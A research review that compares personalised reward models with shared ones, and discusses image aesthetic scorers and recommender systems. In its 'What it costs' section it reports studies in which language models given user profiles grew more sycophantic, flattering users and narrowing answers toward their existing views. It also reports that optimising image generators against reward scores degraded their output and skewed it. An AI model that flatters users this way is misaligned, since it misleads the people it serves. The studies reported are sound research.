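The systems also knew different things. Zervas's system had an estimate of which responses a user likes. The other models had facts about users, such as that someone is a Java developer, and such a fact may say little about how the person wants a recipe written. It doesn't seem to matter much that one system selected responses while the others wrote them, because Zervas found that stating a user's preferences in the prompt worked about as well as choosing among models. (Doing both worked better still.)

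The choice of judge may matter most. The annotators were rating how well an answer suited a stranger, and they agreed with one another only moderately (weighted kappa of 0.31). A hired annotator could easily mark down answers full of programming jokes that the user would love. But the users themselves might have rated the answers no higher, and replacing the annotators with language models wouldn't help, because the models gave personalised answers higher ratings than people did. When Zhang, Liu and August trained reward models on the annotators' ratings, the predictions correlated only about 0.3 with human ratings.

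An average can also hide opposite effects. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), expressive users preferred answers written with access to their profile 63% of the time and critical users 61%, but users who seldom respond preferred them only 38% of the time. Whether a study finds that profiles help or harm could therefore depend on its mix of users. Profiles helped most when the right answer depended on the user and the conversation hadn't yet made that clear.

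Some failures come from using too much information. Language models classified 40–60% of the facts about a user as relevant to a prompt, while each annotator chose only about 20%. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, likewise found that models did better with only the values relevant to a question than with a user's full list.

Zervas's result is harder to reconcile with the failure of personal scores on Community Alignment. His win rates are predictions from estimated preferences, while Eldagla and colleagues counted held-out choices, so their result is stronger evidence about what people pick. But he was choosing between different developers' models, whose styles may differ more than the answers in a typical preference dataset. A direct test would show the same users the personalised and default responses, unlabelled, and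 let them choose.

### The case for personal preferences

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a shared reward serves an "average user" who may not exist. The problem grows when people differ in several ways at once. If directness, formality and length each split people 60/40, and the three preferences are unrelated, a model that follows the majority on each will fully suit only about 22% of people.

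She also argues that personalisation can help people with unusual tastes without making the majority worse off. This is the best argument for personalisation when a chatbot writes for one reader. If Olivia gets an essay that favours Matisse's style and Felicity gets one closer to Picasso's, neither has to accept the other's preference, and a developer needn't decide whose taste is right. But the argument assumes that the system predicts each person's taste correctly. The 60 new people in the Community Alignment test were slightly worse off with a personal score based on five comparisons than with the shared one.

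Fairness is another reason to personalise models. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* that a few developers and researchers usually set the norms for hundreds of millions of users. Letting people adjust a model for themselves would give them some of that power without their having to persuade a majority of raters first.

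### What it costs

An obvious objection to personalised reward models is the amount of data they need, but developers can ask fewer questions by choosing them better. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) skip comparisons whose outcome a user's earlier choices already imply. If a user has repeatedly given up a little clarity for a large gain in accuracy, developers needn't ask her about that trade again. This method depends on her earlier choices being reliable, which the repeat studies give some reason to doubt.

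A system can instead learn from old conversations, which takes no effort from the user but reduces their privacy. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *personalization in practice*, surveyed 1,200 people and found that those who said they valued privacy were still twice as likely to share sensitive chatbot memories when offered 40 cents. They also say that people in marginalised groups may get stereotyped answers if a system uses their identity, and generic answers that don't fit them if it doesn't.

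Flattery is a more serious problem. A personal reward model trained by someone who rewards agreement will learn to favour agreement with them, and no other rater's labels will correct it. Experiments that gave user profiles to finished models suggest that the risk is real, though they did not train personal reward models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), adding a matching profile raised the average rate of sycophancy across 14 models from 22% to 29% in medium-stakes situations. The rate rose from 29% to 46% for GPT-4o but only from 0.2% to 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, so developers can evidently build models that rarely flatter users even when given their profiles.

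*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 13 models. With user profiles and retrieved memories, results worsened by an average of 62% on its measure of sycophancy and 42% on its measure of how far answers narrow to a user's existing preferences. Some failures were minor, such as using irrelevant personal details to explain a balance sheet or the time value of money.

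Narrowing matters because tastes change. Hume's reader moved from Ovid to Horace to Tacitus, which he could hardly have done if he had read only Ovid at twenty. A system that shows Rater 17 only happy endings will also collect only her opinions of happy endings, so it may never learn that she has tired of them. Occasionally showing her a story outside her usual taste would help with both problems, though she would dislike some of those stories.

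In politics, the concern is that people will get different accounts of the same events. Lazovich raised it early on in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, by telling ChatGPT-3.5 about users' political affiliations. Just before the 2026 midterms, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the chatbot's memory on and off. The subtitle of its report, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), summarises the result as "Depends on who's asking!" Most people would accept answers that vary by user when the question is about the best autumn poem, but such variation is much less welcome when the question is about what a Senate candidate has promised.

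### Limits for everyone

Gârbacea replies that developers can manage these risks by applying the same safety rules to every user and personalising only within them. A shared check could first remove false or dangerous outputs, and the personal score could then rank the rest. A user who preferred 398 as the answer to 17 times 24 would still get 408, but the model could write the answer in rhyme if he liked that style.

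This resembles Hume's division between blameless differences and mistakes, and it addresses the worry about flattery only where there is a fact to check. A shared check can stop a chatbot from agreeing that the sum is 398, but it can't easily stop one from telling a poet that his poem is wonderful, because that would require a standard for poems.

Someone also has to set the bounds. Raters disagreed over whether a chatbot should help with a video game about overthrowing the US government, and a personal score can't settle where the bounds should lie, because they must also apply to people who would have chosen differently. Personalisation therefore leaves developers fewer questions on which they have to combine people's judgments, but these are often the questions on which people are least willing to be outvoted.

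## Systems in use: image scorers, creative writing and recommenders

For years, developers of image generators have given each picture a single score for beauty. They use these scores to filter training data and to compare and train generators. Recommender systems for films, books and music, by contrast, have modelled each person's taste almost from the start.

### The mean as a verdict

The older image scorers learn from ratings of single pictures. AVA, a dataset from 2012, contains more than 250,000 photographs from DPChallenge.com and the scores people gave them. Developers train a network to predict each photograph's mean score, or whether the mean is high or low. A photograph that four people rate 1, 1, 9 and 9 therefore counts the same as one that all four rate 5.

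The AVA paper defends using the mean score on the grounds that the scores for a typical photograph form roughly a bell curve. This is a weak defence, because differences in personal taste can also form a bell curve.

Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, trace this practice to Kant. If people disagree about beauty only because private interests get in the way, averaging away their differences should leave a disinterested judgment that holds for everyone. Personalised models start from this universal score and add each person's deviations back. Some early researchers in the field cited Kant, but he would have rejected the method, since he denied that a hundred votes could make a poem beautiful. Averaging also keeps any interest that most raters share. If nearly everyone enjoys looking at good-looking people, that pleasure stays in the score.

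Goree and colleagues take from Korsmeyer the feminist critique that supposedly universal standards of taste absorb the values of people who already have cultural standing. They derived predictions from both this view and the Kantian one. On the Kantian view, average scores should predict everyone's choices about equally well, and facts about the person and the picture should explain the exceptions. On the feminist view, average scores should predict some people's choices better than others', and no list of such facts should reveal which people those are.

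In one study, 165 people, mostly recruited through a university mailing list, compared pairs of photographs from AADB, a dataset with published mean scores. They chose the picture they enjoyed more, or said that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither or found the two too different. The published scores were used to predict either a preferred picture or no preference. These predictions matched 43% of answers on average, ranging from 29% to 57.5% for individuals. Demographics, photographic qualities and subject matter together explained only 2.3% of the variation in whether the scores matched an answer.

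Goree and colleagues conclude that the scores represent some people's tastes much better than others'. The range is poor evidence for this, because with 80 test pairs each, 165 people who all had a true rate of 43% would produce results from about 28% to 57% by luck alone. Their test of personalisation is better evidence. When they fitted a model to each person's answers on 20 other pairs, average accuracy hardly changed, but the standard deviation across people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 points, which is too much for luck to explain. Personalisation raised accuracy for some people and lowered it for others, and the accuracy for a person beforehand didn't predict the accuracy afterwards.

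Later research has examined whose taste the average score reflects. Developers used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, an image scorer, to select training pictures for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the predictor's design followed the taste of one man, the founder of the organisation LAION, and that it favours realistic western and Japanese art. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports that this audit covered about 1.2 billion web images, 249,000 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,000 from WikiArt. At a commonly used cut-off, the predictor was more likely to keep images whose captions mention women and more likely to drop those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The audit suggests that the predictor measures photorealism more than beauty. The predictor's training pictures were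 mostly photographs, and many of the raters were photographers.

### Choosing between generated pictures

Newer scorers learn from pairs, using much the same loss as reward models for text. They differ mainly in whom they ask.

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a website where people wrote prompts for pictures they wanted. The site showed two pictures, and the user picked one or declared a tie. A new picture then replaced the rejected one. The team trained a scorer called PickScore on these choices. A later release of the dataset has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

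For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data-labelling company and trained them with written guidelines. The annotators rated each picture on how well it matched the prompt, how free it was of visual defects and whether it was harmful, then ranked the pictures by preference.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Hume's idea of qualified critics. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. To become raters, candidates had to judge at least 16 out of 20 of these pairs correctly. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each new pair. The team also added choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had made among its pictures.

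| Scorer | Data | Who chose | Agreement | Accuracy on its own test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 583,747 training choices by 4,375 users | People making pictures for themselves | Outside judges matched the user 68.0% of the time | 70.5% |
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts | Trained annotators, mostly college-educated | 65.3% between annotators | 65.1% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million comparisons | Screened raters and Midjourney users | 76.5% on average | 76.9% |

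These accuracies aren't comparable. Pick-a-Pic gives half a point when only the prediction or only the label is a tie, so guessing scores 56.8%. ImageReward's test prompts came from annotators who agreed more than others with the researchers. That choice is reasonable if annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but the result is weaker evidence of everyone else's preferences.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it predicted users' choices better than human judges did. The judges were the team's friends and colleagues, and they didn't know what the user had pictured when writing the prompt. The scorer also has the advantage of averaging over many people's tastes. If tastes differed as much as those measured for abstract paintings in Vienna, and ignoring noise, one viewer's preference would match another's about 58% of the time, while a perfect shared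 score would match 67% of the time. A scorer can therefore predict a stranger's choice better than people can, even with no information about that person.

The HPSv3 team says it gave its raters no fixed standard because preference is subjective. But apart from the Midjourney choices, it kept only pairs on which raters agreed strongly, with a threshold of 90% in one description. A pair that splits the public 60/40, like the autumn poems, would pass that threshold about once in a hundred attempts with nine raters, and less than once in a thousand with 19. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each score, but this filter removed most of the examples that could have taught it where people disagree.

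Still, not every wrong prediction reflects a difference in taste. Using the same training data, Ma and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.5% to 76.9% by replacing CLIP, an older network that matches pictures with captions, with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. A developer who had stopped at 63.5% might have mistaken the older network's limitations for subjectivity among the raters.

### What the scores favour

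Optimising an image generator against a score can produce pictures that people generally like less. Xu and colleagues tried a method called RAFT, which repeatedly trains a generator on pictures that the scorer, ImageReward, ranks highly. People preferred the retrained generator's pictures to the original's 50% of the time after one round, 31% after two and 21% after three. The team's own method, which follows the score's gradient directly and mixes in ordinary training, reached 59%. Since both methods used ImageReward, the decline came partly from how RAFT optimised the score.

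Image scorers also give certain subjects higher scores. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) altered 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs of faces, producing 16,000 pictures. Seven models scored the pictures with an empty caption, so that no prompt could justify a preference. The models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to attractive faces. Many of these models started from CLIP, and the researchers suggest that the pattern emerged only with preference training. ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its guidelines put the least weight on personal taste.

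Averaging should produce this result. The Vienna study found that people's tastes in faces overlap much more than their tastes in abstract art, so a preference for attractive faces remains when a scorer pools thousands of choices. The scorer then rates a picture higher for a good-looking face, even when the user cares about something else in the picture.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) optimised pictures to raise their reward-model scores. With ImageReward and HPS, a forerunner of HPSv3, pictures of varied people converged on White subjects. Optimisation also made pictures more sexualised. The researchers could compare pictures before and after, so this is better evidence about the scores than a survey of finished images. However, the generator still determines which changes are easy to make.

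*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) tested what happens when someone wants an ugly picture. The researchers took photographs from AVA with deliberate effects such as motion blur or grain. For each photograph, they wrote one prompt that asked for the effect and another that described only the subject. An image generator made a clean picture from the second prompt. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean picture against the first prompt, and gave the photograph a much lower score.

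The researchers read this as a bias towards one standard of beauty. The comparison is imperfect, since a generated picture may match the wording of a caption more closely than the photograph that inspired it. But there was also a smaller gap when both pictures came from AI. A polished picture is a worse response to a request for grain, so calling this a failure doesn't require a theory of taste.

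These experiments show the direction in which a score pushes a generator, but they don't measure how many styles it can still produce afterwards. To measure that, researchers would have to generate many pictures for each prompt before and after reward training, and compare how much the pictures within each set differ. The common complaint that AI pictures all look alike is weaker evidence, because most people see only the pictures that someone chose to post. Some narrowing may also happen before reward training, for example when developers use LAION's predictor to decide which pictures a generator learns from.

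### Measuring variety in writing

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with help from GPT-3, or with help from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. This suggests that the further training caused the similarity, but that training used example answers as well as a reward model, so the reward model may not be the cause.

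*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023), compared models that had only imitated example answers with models that had then trained against a reward, and found that the reward stage substantially reduced the variety of outputs. The tasks were summarising posts and following instructions, where variety matters less than in fiction. A drop in variety also does not show which outputs disappeared, and if they were clumsy stories, few readers will miss them.

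The formula for training under a penalty shows why the starting model matters. Suppose a model already rhymes in nine autumn poems out of ten, and raters prefer the rhyming poem 60/40. With a penalty weight of 1, training multiplies the odds of rhyme by 1.5, and the share of rhyming poems rises from 90% to 93%. A critic who saw only the finished model would probably blame the raters for a habit the model mostly had before training. With a weight of 0.1, the share rises to 99.8%, so training removes nearly all the unrhymed poems.

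The labels for creative writing also come from very different people. Spangher and colleagues' collection includes book deals, hundreds of thousands of decisions by moderators about stories posted online, and 144 *Saturday Night Live* sketches, of which 72 aired and 72 were cut for time. A publisher offers a deal partly because it expects the book to sell, and a moderator who removes a story may be enforcing a rule about length. Community votes are closer to a measure of what readers like, but the collection records them as totals, which can't show whether the people who liked one story also liked another.

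### One set of numbers per person

Recommender systems keep that information. A standard method, matrix factorisation, starts from a large table with a row for each person and a column for each film, in which most entries are blank. It gives every person and every film a short list of numbers, called factors, and predicts

rating = overall average + film effect + person effect + (person's factors · film's factors)

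Suppose the average rating is 3.5, a film is rated 0.3 above average, and Marta rates everything 0.2 lower than other people do. If her factors are 0.8 and −0.5 and the film's are 1.0 and 0.4, the last term is 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, and her predicted rating is 3.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 4.2. The system starts with arbitrary factors, compares its predictions with the known ratings, and adjusts the person's and the film's numbers to reduce each error. Nobody specifies what the factors mean, though one might turn out to distinguish slow films from fast ones. The formula has the same parts as the model for the Vienna paintings, and its last term is meant to predict private taste.

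Neighbourhood methods don't use factors. One version in *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* (2026) finds the 50 customers whose histories are most like a shopper's and recommends what those customers liked.

These recommenders depend on many people rating the same items. A film on MovieLens, a film-rating site, may have thousands of ratings, from which the system learns the film's factors. A newly generated picture has no ratings, so an image scorer has to work out everything from the picture itself. A personalised reward model has to do the same, even though it uses the recommenders' idea of a few weights per person.

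Even with plenty of ratings, recommenders miss things that people know about themselves. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that MovieLens members predicted how they would rate films more accurately than several recommenders did, including one that used matrix factorisation with 64 factors and was trained on up to 33 million ratings.

So it may help to use people's own descriptions of their tastes, as GPT-5 did successfully in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2025) likewise found that showing a language model someone's reviews improved its predictions of their ratings.

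*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compares three records of the same people's tastes: their interactions with items, a written profile, and a table of features that a language model extracted from the profile. For people with short histories, predictions from the written profile were much better than collaborative filtering (prediction from other people's behaviour). The profile-based predictions stayed competitive as histories grew. The table kept most of the useful information, and combining all three records worked best.

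A language model needs a person's own words or history to simulate their tastes, and a demographic label is a poor substitute. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, found that when language models simulate people's tastes, the simulated people like far too many things. The models also caricature the links between taste and gender or race, and reproduce outdated links with class.

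### Personal profiles in products

Some companies already sell products that adapt to each user's taste. Midjourney introduced personal style profiles in 2024. A user ranks pairs of pictures, and the generator then favours the styles they picked. Midjourney turned this feature on by default in version 7, released in April 2025. That suggests the company thinks a single style isn't enough, but it doesn't show how well the profiles predict what users like.

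*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), from the music service Deezer, studies profiles that language models write from people's listening histories. Listeners can read and edit such a profile, which they couldn't usefully do with a list of 64 numbers. The researchers asked listeners whether they recognised themselves in the descriptions and checked whether the profiles served some users or kinds of music worse than others.

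Public data allow similar experiments with pictures, because Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a personal reward to each of the 631 users with the most comparisons and tests it on 50 held-out pairs per user. Those pairs are enough to detect a small average benefit across users. But an accuracy of 70% for one user could easily be seven points too high or too low, so a developer still wouldn't know which users the personal reward helps.

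### Choices depend on what people see

Records of use can't show what people would have chosen from a different selection. Suppose a site shows someone 90 portraits and 10 abstract pictures, and she saves half of each, 45 portraits and 5 abstracts. A system that counts saves will rank portraits higher and show her more of them, though she likes both equally. Dividing saves by the number of pictures shown of each kind corrects this mistake, but it can't measure her taste for sculpture if the site never showed her any.

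Pick-a-Pic has the same problem in a milder form. Its pictures came from a few related generators. The chosen picture stayed on the screen, so each user's earlier choices influenced what they compared next. Users came to the site through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and people who disliked everything the generators made had little reason to stay and vote.

One remedy is to show some items at random. The dataset behind *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* includes people's ratings of random items as well as recommended ones, so researchers can check whether a model predicts taste for items that a recommender would not have shown. An image generator could similarly include an occasional picture that its scorer ranks low. Random selection is still limited to what the system can make, so people cannot vote for a style that training has already removed.
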